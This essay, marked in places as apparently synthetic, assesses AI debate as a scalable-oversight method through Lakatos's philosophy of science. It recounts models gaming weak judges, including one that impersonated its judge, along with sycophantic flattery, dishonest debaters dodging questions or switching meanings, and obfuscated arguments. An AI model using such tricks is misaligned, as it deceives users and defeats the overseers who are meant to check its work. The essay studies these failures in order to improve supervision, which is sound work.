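# Is AI debate a progressive or a stalling research programme?

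## How AI debate is meant to supervise stronger systems

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably check alone. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge less capable than either of them, the judge picks a winner, and training makes the winning behaviour more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since spent eight years on proofs, experiments and training runs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the experimental results as mixed, with gains in some settings and none in others, so it remains unclear whether the research is progressing.

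### Where ordinary feedback runs out

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then shape its behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Training methods differ in what scores the model's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judgments with a model's, which costs far less. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the response with the right answer, or runs the code to see whether it works. RLVR applies only where somebody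 can verify the output objectively (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so it can't score a forty-page research plan, for example, which has no answer key.

For much valuable work, the reward is a judgement, and judgements contain errors. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model can do this without any ill intent. Suppose the score of a response y to a prompt x is r(x, y) = u(x, y) + e(x, y), where u is the true quality and e is the scorer's error. The error may average out to zero over the responses that people originally compared. But training favours the responses that score highest, and these tend to have a large positive e. As Liu and colleagues note, training also drifts towards kinds of response that were rare or absent in the original data, where nobody tested the scorer.

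OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the ratings probably contributed. The small group of users who tried it before launch had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

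A model can learn to exploit a weaker AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics with a less capable model as the only judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about nine in ten responses by 30% of the way through training.

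The best-known experiment with human evaluators is less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people without making the answers any better. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported problems with the reading-comprehension task in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw a version so short that 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. When they restored the story and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the story again, the newer model learned almost nothing, but it didn't hack either. They reran only one of the settings, and they accept that human feedback creates an incentive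 to mislead, but their results suggest that training with a scorer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may produce either a persuasive model or one that has learned very little.

### The 2018 game

Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by what the human can still contribute. Some tasks a person can demonstrate, and the model imitates. Others a person cannot perform but can recognise when they go well (a robot doing a backflip, say), and there a score is enough. Beyond those lie answers whose flaws are too subtle for the person to find. A second AI could point the flaws out, but its criticism might be wrong too, and so might the criticism of the criticism. Debate lets that chain run until it reaches something the person can settle:

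1. Two debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. Normally the answers conflict, though the rules allow them to match.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to win more often.

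"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. This narrows the judge's task from comparing every possible destination to deciding whether the passport can arrive in time. The debate stops when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first feels sure.

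Each debater picks the line of attack it thinks strongest instead of listing every consideration for and against Bali, and it loses if it abandons that line, for instance by switching to Hawaii halfway through. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, because that depends on a vast tree of possible continuations, but the novice can watch two champions play the game out and count the score. If both players are strong, the one path they take through the tree is evidence about the rest of it.

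The debaters get strong through self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides. As one side improves, the other has to improve to keep up. Self-play had already produced superhuman Go programs by 2018. It also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which the proposal needs because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't expose.

### The hope and the worry

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A lying debater has to keep a false story consistent while an equally skilled opponent is rewarded for exposing its flaws. If the claim holds, honest debaters will win more often, so training models to win will also train them to be honest. Irving and colleagues hoped that at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone) both debaters would tell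 the truth as convincingly as they could. They also hoped that ordinary training methods would find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures. A proof about idealised players supported the idea in theory, but they said that whether the claim holds for real models and human judges was an empirical question.

In the proposed design, the debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments assigned one debater the wrong answer, which makes the results easier to measure but tests a different game from the one proposed.

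Debate rewards whichever debater convinces the judge, so telling the truth is rewarded only when it helps to do that. The paper acknowledges the danger in a heading that reads, "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Irving and colleagues rejected the natural fix of rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody can define honesty well enough to score it and the two could therefore collude on a consistent set of lies. They added that any model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit its reward function. That is true, but it shows only that debate is no worse than the alternatives in this respect.

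Debate adds to RLHF an opponent with a motive to expose a model's tricks, but this helps only if the judge recognises the tricks when they are exposed. Judge hacking is the form of reward hacking in which a model wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. If the judge favours long and emphatic answers, both debaters will learn to give them, and having two debaters is then no protection. The 2018 paper identifies belief bias as such a weakness in humans, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. It also warns that two debaters might both become honest during training and, with no lies to catch, lose the habit of catching them. The first to go back to lying would then beat the other.

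### Six pixels

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. A version trained on four pixels was 48.2% accurate. The two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six pixels, or four in the second version. The debater whose digit the judge then rated more likely won.

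A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each debater's moves by simulating 10,000 continuations against the judge itself. The researchers decided in advance which debater would be honest. The setup favoured the liar, because the program tried all nine false digits on every image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The researchers also ran a version that was harder for the honest debater, in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

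| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest side wins, liar uncommitted | Honest side wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The well-known jump from 59.4% to 88.9% combines the effect of letting debaters choose the pixels with the effect of making the liar commit to one digit. The judge alone chose among ten digits, but in the committed debate it chose between two. The uncommitted debate, where the judge again chose among ten, is the fairer comparison. There, the debaters' choice of pixels added 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The rest of the gain came with the commitment rule. Irving and colleagues reasonably regard commitment as part of debate proper, though holding a debater to a digit is much easier than holding it to a position in prose. In the hardest case (four pixels, no commitment, honest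 debater moving first), the honest debater won 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

The experiment also left out most of what makes debate difficult. The debaters' evidence consisted of pixels, which cannot be false in the way sentences can. The debaters knew more than the judge but did not reason better, whereas a future supervisor will have to judge systems that do both. Because the researchers assigned the honest role, the experiment showed that honesty had the advantage under near-perfect play, but it could not test whether a model would become honest through training.

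OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter public account of the work, calls the experiments quite preliminary. It also describes an informal game as a step towards debate in ordinary language. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. They may say anything, true or not, and each may show the judge one pixel. The honest player tended to win, but OpenAI published no count of the games.

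### Training by debate and using a debate

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train a model. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards that change the model, which can then answer questions directly once training is over. Users need never see a debate, because the game can stop after the second step. Debate can also serve as an aid while a model is in use. Two models argue, and someone reads the exchange and decides what to believe, but neither model changes. Much of the confusion about the evidence comes from treating results about one use as results about the other.

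The name "debate" also covers a third practice, which researchers usually call multi-agent debate, in which several models read one another's answers, revise their own, and often vote. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes it from debate for oversight and cites several evaluations in which it did not reliably beat a single well-prompted model or repeated samples from one model. Those results are evidence about whether models improve each other's answers, but they reveal little about supervision because there is no judge weaker than the debaters.

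Most experiments on debate for oversight have used models that were not trained to debate. Training is expensive, and it seems sensible to test first whether arguments help a judge at all. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a large study of this kind, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and said it gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method. The theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only to debaters whose training has converged. A poor result with models fresh from ordinary chatbot training may understate how well the method works, because they have not practised exposing lies, while a good result may overstate it, because they have not practised manipulating that particular judge.

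These studies compare debate with the same few baselines. In direct judging, the judge answers without hearing any argument. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Kenton and Siegel's team made its consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which the human cannot tell good answers from bad. They conceded that this makes consultancy a weak baseline. Open consultancy is fairer because the consultant picks its own answer. Direct judging is often the harder baseline to beat, and a judge who does just as well alone has gained nothing from the debate. Many experiments also let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot. This information asymmetry guarantees that the debaters have something to tell the judge, much as in the MNIST game.

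The measures differ as well. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. Proposal accuracy is used in newer formats, where one model, the proposer, gives an answer and another, the critic, argues against it. It is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe a training experiment by another group in which the proposer's answers improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Someone who wanted to read a debate before making a decision would call that a failure, but it could count as a success for a developer who plans to discard the critic and keep the proposer, at least until the judge's errors begin to make the proposer's answers worse too.

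## Criteria for judging whether a research programme progresses

When the same result can count as a failure for one use of debate and a success for another, a supporter can easily explain away bad results. They can say that the judge was too weak or that nobody had trained the debaters, and sometimes they will be right. Telling a fair excuse from an evasion is an old problem in the philosophy of science, and the best-known treatment of it is by the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974).

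### Hard cores and protective belts

Lakatos was answering Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong. On a simple reading of Popper, scientists should drop a theory as soon as it fails a test. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, objected that no test checks a theory on its own. Suppose a radio telescope finds planets where a theory of gravity rules them out. Either the theory of gravity or the theory of how the telescope works may be wrong. The failed prediction shows only that the central theory and everything else used to make the prediction are not all true.

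Lakatos judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core C but differ in their protective belt B. In Newton's programme, the core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The belt includes assumptions about the masses of the planets and the way air bends light. When a prediction fails, members of the programme keep the core and change something in the belt, so the theory changes from "C and B₁" to "C and B₂". Protecting the core is a decision, which Lakatos thought reasonable because scientists who abandoned every theory at its first failure would never find out what any of them could do.

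A good programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for improving its models that exists before those models fail. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave them size, set them spinning and let them pull on one another. According to Lakatos, theoretical difficulties prompted the early steps, not observations. Newton knew his first models were false and knew roughly what would replace them, so evidence against any one of them hardly mattered.

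Without some test of the changes made to a programme's theories, the freedom to make them would excuse any amount of stubbornness. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact that its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A progressive programme is both. Otherwise it is degenerating, or stalling, and explains facts only after they are discovered by chance or by a rival programme. The standard is lenient about timing, since in 1968 Lakatos required new content at every step but confirmation only occasionally.

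Lakatos also separated three faults that people lump together under the name "ad hoc":

- The rescue predicts nothing new. Redefining a word so that the counterexample no longer falls under the theory is the usual case.
- The rescue makes new predictions, but none of them comes true. His example is the Lorentz–FitzGerald hypothesis that bodies shrink slightly along their direction of motion.
- The rescue makes new predictions and some come true, but it has no connection with the programme's plan. Max Planck's first correction to a formula for radiation was of this sort, and Planck himself disliked it as arbitrary.

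A programme gains nothing from a rescue that has either of the first two faults. The third fault is more of a warning sign, and it matters in fields like machine learning, where anyone who tries enough variations will eventually find one that works.

*On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) reviews several attempts to define "ad hoc" and concludes that scientists apply the label by taste, since later data can clear a hypothesis of the charge. That possibility is a good reason to date the verdict, but we can still ask what a hypothesis added to rescue a programme had predicted, and what had come true, by that date.

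### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed measurably from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and changed an auxiliary assumption in its protective belt. He supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched near that position from Berlin and found Neptune within about one degree of it.

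In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the sun was shifting 38 arcseconds a century faster than the theory predicted (later astronomers revised the figure to 43). He proposed that a planet, or a group of small bodies, lay inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer announced that he had already seen such a planet cross the sun. Astronomers searched for the planet, which was named Vulcan, for decades without finding it.

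Le Verrier proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to defend Newton's theory. Both hypotheses gave astronomers a place to look, so both were theoretically progressive, but only Neptune brought empirical progress. Nobody could have known which would succeed by inspecting the hypotheses when Le Verrier proposed them, and an astronomer who rejected all such hypotheses on principle would have missed Neptune. The warning signs came later, when each failed search for Vulcan could be answered by saying that it was smaller, or a swarm too faint to see. Each such answer left astronomers with less to look for.

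Such retreats can still be respectable. Lakatos used to tell his students about an imaginary Newtonian who sees a planet stray from its predicted path and blames the pull of an unseen neighbour. When no neighbour is found, he says a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and when no cloud is found, he blames a fault in the satellite's instruments. Lakatos called this an outstanding success if every step added a new testable prediction and some of those predictions were confirmed.

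Astronomers knew about the Mercury anomaly for half a century but kept Newton's theory. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity yields the missing 43 arcseconds. Lakatos thought it typical for a programme to survive failed tests until a better one overtakes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), it is less clear that he thought scientists should always wait for a replacement, since he seemed content to see Marxism abandoned without a rival theory to replace it.

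### Facts that were already known

Lakatos at first required a novel fact to be unexpected, which *On Novel Facts* explains as both unknown and improbable in the light of accepted knowledge. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades, so by this definition it gave general relativity no support, which hardly anyone believed. Under an amendment that Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 and Lakatos accepted, a known fact can count as novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. Einstein had been working on other problems, and his explanation of Mercury's orbit was a by-product.

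John Worrall, a student of Lakatos, turned the point into a rule against double counting: a fact used to build a theory cannot also support it. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen the number to fit Mercury's orbit, so the fit was guaranteed. General relativity also fits the orbit, but it has no number that Einstein could have adjusted to make it fit.

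Lakatos credits John Maynard Keynes with a serious objection to all this. The probability of a theory given some evidence depends only on the theory and the evidence, so it shouldn't matter which came first. Worrall's rule avoids the objection because it concerns how freely a theory could be adjusted to fit the evidence, which has little to do with dates. Hall could have matched almost any figure for Mercury, so he ran no risk in matching the real one. Worrall later granted that such a fit favours one version of a theory over others with the same core, though it doesn't support the core itself. In practice, outsiders often can't tell which facts a theorist used, and the obvious remedy is to write predictions down in advance.

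### Counterexamples to a theorem

Part of the case for debate consists of proofs, which don't predict observations and so need a separate standard. Lakatos had supplied one in *Proofs and Refutations*, a set of articles from 1963–64 written as a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student then offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

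One response to the hollow cube, a counterexample to Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, is to declare that it was never a proper polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It saves the formula by narrowing the definition of a polyhedron, and nobody learns anything from the counterexample. Anyone who keeps doing this will end up with the tautology that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra for which V − E + F = 2.

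A better response starts by asking which step of the proof the hollow cube breaks. The proof in the dialogue, due to Cauchy, removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat like a sheet of rubber. A hollow cube has two separate surfaces, and removing a face from one leaves the other closed, so the stretching step fails. The mathematician can then restrict the theorem to solids whose surface one can stretch flat after removing a face. The new theorem covers fewer solids than the original, but it shows why the formula holds, and anyone can check its condition without first counting corners, edges and faces. The repair may also exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a cube with a square hole bored through it, which satisfies the formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2) even though a ban on solids with holes rules it out.

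Theorists of debate have made repairs of this kind. Some later proofs assume a stable decomposition, which is a breakdown of a claim into sub-claims where a few small errors do not overturn the conclusion. This assumption is valuable if people can recognise which questions satisfy it before a debate begins, but it is monster-barring if the only sign of a stable decomposition is that the honest side won.

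A research programme may produce sound theorems without progressing. Lakatos made this criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Carnap solved one sub-problem after another, but increasingly these were problems his own approach had created. By the end he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Debate theory is open to the same criticism if each theorem only repairs the one before and none brings the supervision of real models any closer.

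### How long to wait

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan measured progress by problems solved instead of by novel predictions. A solved problem counts whether or not anyone predicted the solution. He weighted solved problems by their importance and set them against the anomalies and conceptual difficulties that a body of research leaves unresolved. The weighting is the weak point, because Laudan gave no agreed way to do it and enthusiasts can always find many small problems that their programme has solved.

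His other idea, that accepting a theory and pursuing it are different decisions, is more useful for judging a young programme. It makes sense to accept and rely on the approach that has solved the most problems so far, but it can be just as sensible to work on one that has solved few and is now solving them quickly. Someone could therefore refuse to trust debate with any important decision and still fund research on it.

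Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and opponent, pointed out that Lakatos had set no time limit for a stalling programme to recover. If scientists must leave a programme when it stalls, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they need not, the criteria rule nothing out and the position amounts to "anything goes". Feyerabend dedicated *Against Method* (1975) to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist".

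A research programme that seems to be failing can recover. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chemists measured chlorine's at about 35.5, but Prout's followers blamed impure samples and worked on better purification. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the idea had no foundation. Lakatos recounts that the explanation came only after 1910, when Ernest Rutherford's school realised that two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction but differ physically. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two such forms.

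In a more embarrassing case, Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged in 1974 that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn documented gains in IQ scores between generations that were far too large for heredity to explain, and the environmental programme overtook its hereditarian rival.

Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that he was offering appraisal, not advice. In his view, people may stay with a stalling programme as long as they admit that it is stalling, and the score must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no fuller answer in his surviving letters and treats the problem as open. An honest public score still helps people decide about money and careers, but any deadline for abandoning a programme has to come from somewhere else.

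### When the aim is to build something

Lakatos wrote about programmes that try to explain nature. Supporters of debate are trying to build a method, and this changes how to judge whether their programme is progressing.

Researchers can redesign a debate in a way that Le Verrier couldn't redesign Mercury, so changing the rules after a failure is ordinary engineering, not evasion. The new rules should be judged by whether they work on tasks that weren't used to choose them. This is Worrall's rule again, and machine learning researchers already follow a version of it when they keep their test data separate from their training data.

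The drawback of redesign is that no experiment could refute the claim that some form of debate will work, even if every form tried so far has failed. An experiment can only show that a particular protocol fails with a named kind of judge and a named kind of question. A verdict on the programme therefore has to rest on the trend across protocols.

A method can also succeed while the theory behind it is wrong. Suppose judges do better with debates simply because they read more text about the question. Laudan could credit debate with a solved problem, but Lakatos would have no reason to credit its core, because the contest between the debaters didn't cause the improvement. Comparisons with other ways of informing the judge are meant to show whether the contest itself helps. They also serve a practical purpose that matters less in pure science. Physicists would want to know a true theory of gravity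 even if a cruder one were easier to use, but there is no reason to adopt a method of supervision that takes more resources than a rival and works no better.

A method built for a purpose has a deadline, which Lakatos's account of research programmes left out. Debate has to work before developers need to rely on it, and if it were vindicated a century late, as Prout's hypothesis was, that would be of no use to them.

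### Debate as a research programme

Irving and colleagues did not write in Lakatos's terms, but their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is the natural candidate for a hard core. Someone who rejected this claim might still use two models to check each other's work but would have no reason to expect a debate between them to favour the truth. In 2018 Irving and colleagues left the claim to be tested by experiment, so they did not treat it as untouchable. Whether it has since become untouchable depends on how researchers respond when a test goes badly.

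Nearly everything else belongs to the protective belt, including the number and order of turns, the judge's instructions, what the judge can look up, which questions suit debate, and how the debaters are trained. Training belongs there because if one algorithm fails to find honest play, researchers can try others.

The 2018 paper also contains a positive heuristic that in places resembles Newton's. Irving and colleagues began with a simple game and listed the simplifications to remove later. If a question or an answer is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can reveal short extracts. If human time is too expensive, a model can learn to predict the human verdict. A system that acts in the world can hold one debate for each action. They also suggested dealing with biased judges by taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions,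 training people to judge, or keeping to questions that people judge well. A researcher who adopts one of these repairs today is following the plan, but the repair must still make its own predictions to count as progress.

One assumption in the protective belt, that human judges are good enough, could protect the core from almost any failure. Irving and colleagues argue that once judges are above some threshold of ability, only the debaters' own capacity limits debate in practice, and that whether people are above it is an open question. Unless somebody can measure that threshold independently, every failure with human judges can be blamed on judges who fell below it. Failures can also be blamed on too little training for the debaters. Either explanation may be right, as the prediction of Neptune was, but unless somebody says how good a judge, or how much training, would be enough, it only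 excuses the failure, as the proposed planet Vulcan did for Newtonian gravity.

### Six predictions

The core yields six predictions that experiments or proofs can test. All the text supporting them comes from Irving and colleagues (2018), who wrote before anyone had run formal experiments with debates in ordinary language.

| Prediction | Basis in 2018 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Debate beats direct judging | Optimal play should produce honest information far beyond the judge's own abilities | Stated before the tests |
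| 2. Debate beats consultancy | In theory, a two-sided game settles more kinds of question than one system offering evidence | Reconstruction |
| 3. Judges become more accurate as debaters grow stronger | One line of argument is evidence about all the others if the debaters are strong enough | Reconstruction from a claim about near-perfect play |
| 4. Extra rounds help | In theory, each added round widens the range of questions that debate can settle | Stated for idealised judges, reconstruction for real ones |
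| 5. Training to win makes answers truer | At every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth, and self-play may find one | Stated before the tests, as a hope |
| 6. An honest debater needs no more computation than a dishonest one | None, because the proof allows the debaters unlimited computation | Reconstruction |

A change in vocabulary affects predictions 1 and 2. In their abstract, Irving and colleagues compare debate with "direct judging", meaning a judge who checks evidence that a single system supplies. That is closer to what experimenters now call consultancy than to a judge working alone. Their theory therefore supports prediction 2 at least as well as prediction 1, even though they never used that term. If debate does no better than a judge alone, the task may have been too easy for arguments to matter, but if it does no better than consultancy, the opponent is adding nothing,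 which challenges the programme's core. Beating consultancy is weaker evidence in debate's favour, because the usual consultant is easy to beat.

Prediction 3 is the boldest of the six. Common sense suggests that more skilful persuaders will fool a weak judge more often, so a steady rise in the judge's accuracy as debaters improve would be novel even in Lakatos's original, strict sense. The prediction is also the most important one for scalable oversight, which aims to supervise systems that keep improving. But the 2018 argument describes only strong play, and debaters might learn to mislead before they learn to expose each other. A dip in accuracy over a narrow range of ability therefore would not refute the prediction, but a decline that continued as debaters improved would be very hard to explain away.

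In the holiday example, each new fact about the passport reverses the judge's view. An extra statement can therefore make the verdict worse for a while, so prediction 4 has to be about finished debates. It also doesn't apply to questions that a single exchange already settles. Irving and colleagues themselves proposed a suitable test, which is to choose a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and see how the bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three.

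Prediction 5 links debate's intended use as a training method to experiments in which someone assigns the honest and dishonest roles. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if the honest side beats every liar, a debater trained to optimal play would become honest. This inference depends on training getting near optimal play. They worried in 2018 that it might not, so a training run that falls short shouldn't count as an unforeseen difficulty.

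Debate's supporters can claim the least foresight for prediction 6. Self-play gives both debaters similar resources, so the liar wins if exposing a lie takes far more computation than telling it. Researchers saw clearly that debate must avoid this only when they ran into obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose error neither debater can find with feasible effort. A protocol designed to avoid it would solve a known problem, in Laudan's sense, but would earn credit by Lakatos's standard only if it succeeded on questions its designers had not already worked through.

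## What the first proof showed and why obfuscated arguments limited it

The 2018 proposal included a theorem about how hard a question a weak judge can settle by watching a debate. In the theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and when people tried debate on physics problems in 2019 and 2020, a dishonest debater could exploit those limits.

### What a weak judge can settle

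Complexity theory sorts questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with the length n of the question. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100 that means a million steps, while a method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The theorem involves three classes of question:

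- P contains the questions that a polynomial-time method can answer.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time method can check. Solving a giant sudoku may be very hard, but checking a completed grid is easy.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a method can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is who wins from a given Go position when the number of moves is limited. A computer can play out every continuation in turn and reuse the same memory, though it might need longer than the age of the universe.

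PSPACE includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is far larger.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that answers yes or no. Alone, H can decide only questions in P. If an AI system supplies evidence x for H to check, H can also decide questions in NP. In a debate, Alice chooses x to make H answer yes, and Bob replies with y to make it answer no. Alice can force a win exactly when there is an x that makes H answer yes for every y. Each further statement in the debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition.

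| Statements | What perfect play decides | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | There is an x such that H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Polynomially many | There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z … | PSPACE |

The theorem states that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. Its proof takes two sentences, because a textbook result shows that one can rewrite every PSPACE question as a chain like the one in the last row. The debaters fill in the chain turn by turn, and Alice can force a win only if the chain is true.

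The mathematics was already old in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying question to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981. The new suggestion in 2018 was that the same structure could supervise AI systems, which the theorem can't test.

### One disputed half at a time

A short debate can settle a PSPACE question, even though such questions can involve exponentially many facts. Counting prime numbers shows how this works.

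Suppose Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to say how many lie in each half, and she says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second count is right, so Bob challenges the first. Alice splits her five into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob challenges the second count. Alice says one of the two is in 6 to 7 and the other is in 8 to 10. Bob challenges 8 to 10, and Alice soon has to name a prime in that range. She names 9, and she loses because the judge can check that 9 is divisible by 3.

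If Alice's total is false, at least one of her two half-totals must be false too, so Bob can keep picking a false half until one number is left. If her total is true and she answers honestly, both halves are true and Bob loses whichever he picks. Each round halves the range, so a claim about all the numbers up to a billion takes about 30 rounds. The judge does one addition per round and checks a single number at the end. The same method works for a long calculation if Alice states the result at the halfway point and Bob says which half contains the mistake. Irving and colleagues hoped it would also work for ordinary arguments, which they thought were long mainly because they branch.

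The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, and it allows a different judge for each kind of question. Real debates rely on human judges, who make mistakes and can't be designed to fit the question. The method for long calculations also fails if the steps involve chance, because Alice can pick random events that are each plausible but very improbable together. Irving and colleagues pointed this out but had no general remedy.

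The most important assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob knows which half to challenge only because he can count the primes in both. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and didn't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They hoped that learned shortcuts would instead let a model point to the faulty part of an argument far too long for anyone to read.

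### Physics debates between people

Language models were still too weak for this kind of debate in 2019, so Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI used people. *Writeup* describes debates between people who understood physics, in front of judges who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means available.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, counterintuitive problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted questions that the debaters could answer by understanding the physics, not just by observing the result. A problem about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happened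 but nobody on the team could explain why.

The team originally planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare them with direct judging and with a simple form of consultancy, a single written explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan. The workers rushed, but even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour with the debaters didn't reliably find the right answer. The researchers then set a harder target of more than 90% correct verdicts with at most ten minutes per judgement, and tried out new rules mostly among themselves. This let them find faults quickly, but it meant giving up the comparisons that would have tested predictions 1 and 2. Beth Barnes, who led much of the work, told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work.

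In free-text debates, the dishonest side dodged questions. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and raised a question of their own. The judge lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The team therefore split debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters stated a few claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. Whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the debate.

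### Cross-examination and other repairs

Splitting arguments into short claims made them more ambiguous. In the melting-ice problem, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

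The team responded with cross-examination, which lets each debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a given statement. The copy has no information about which step was later disputed, so it can't choose the meaning that would help in that dispute. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks the step that is false on that reading. If they vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

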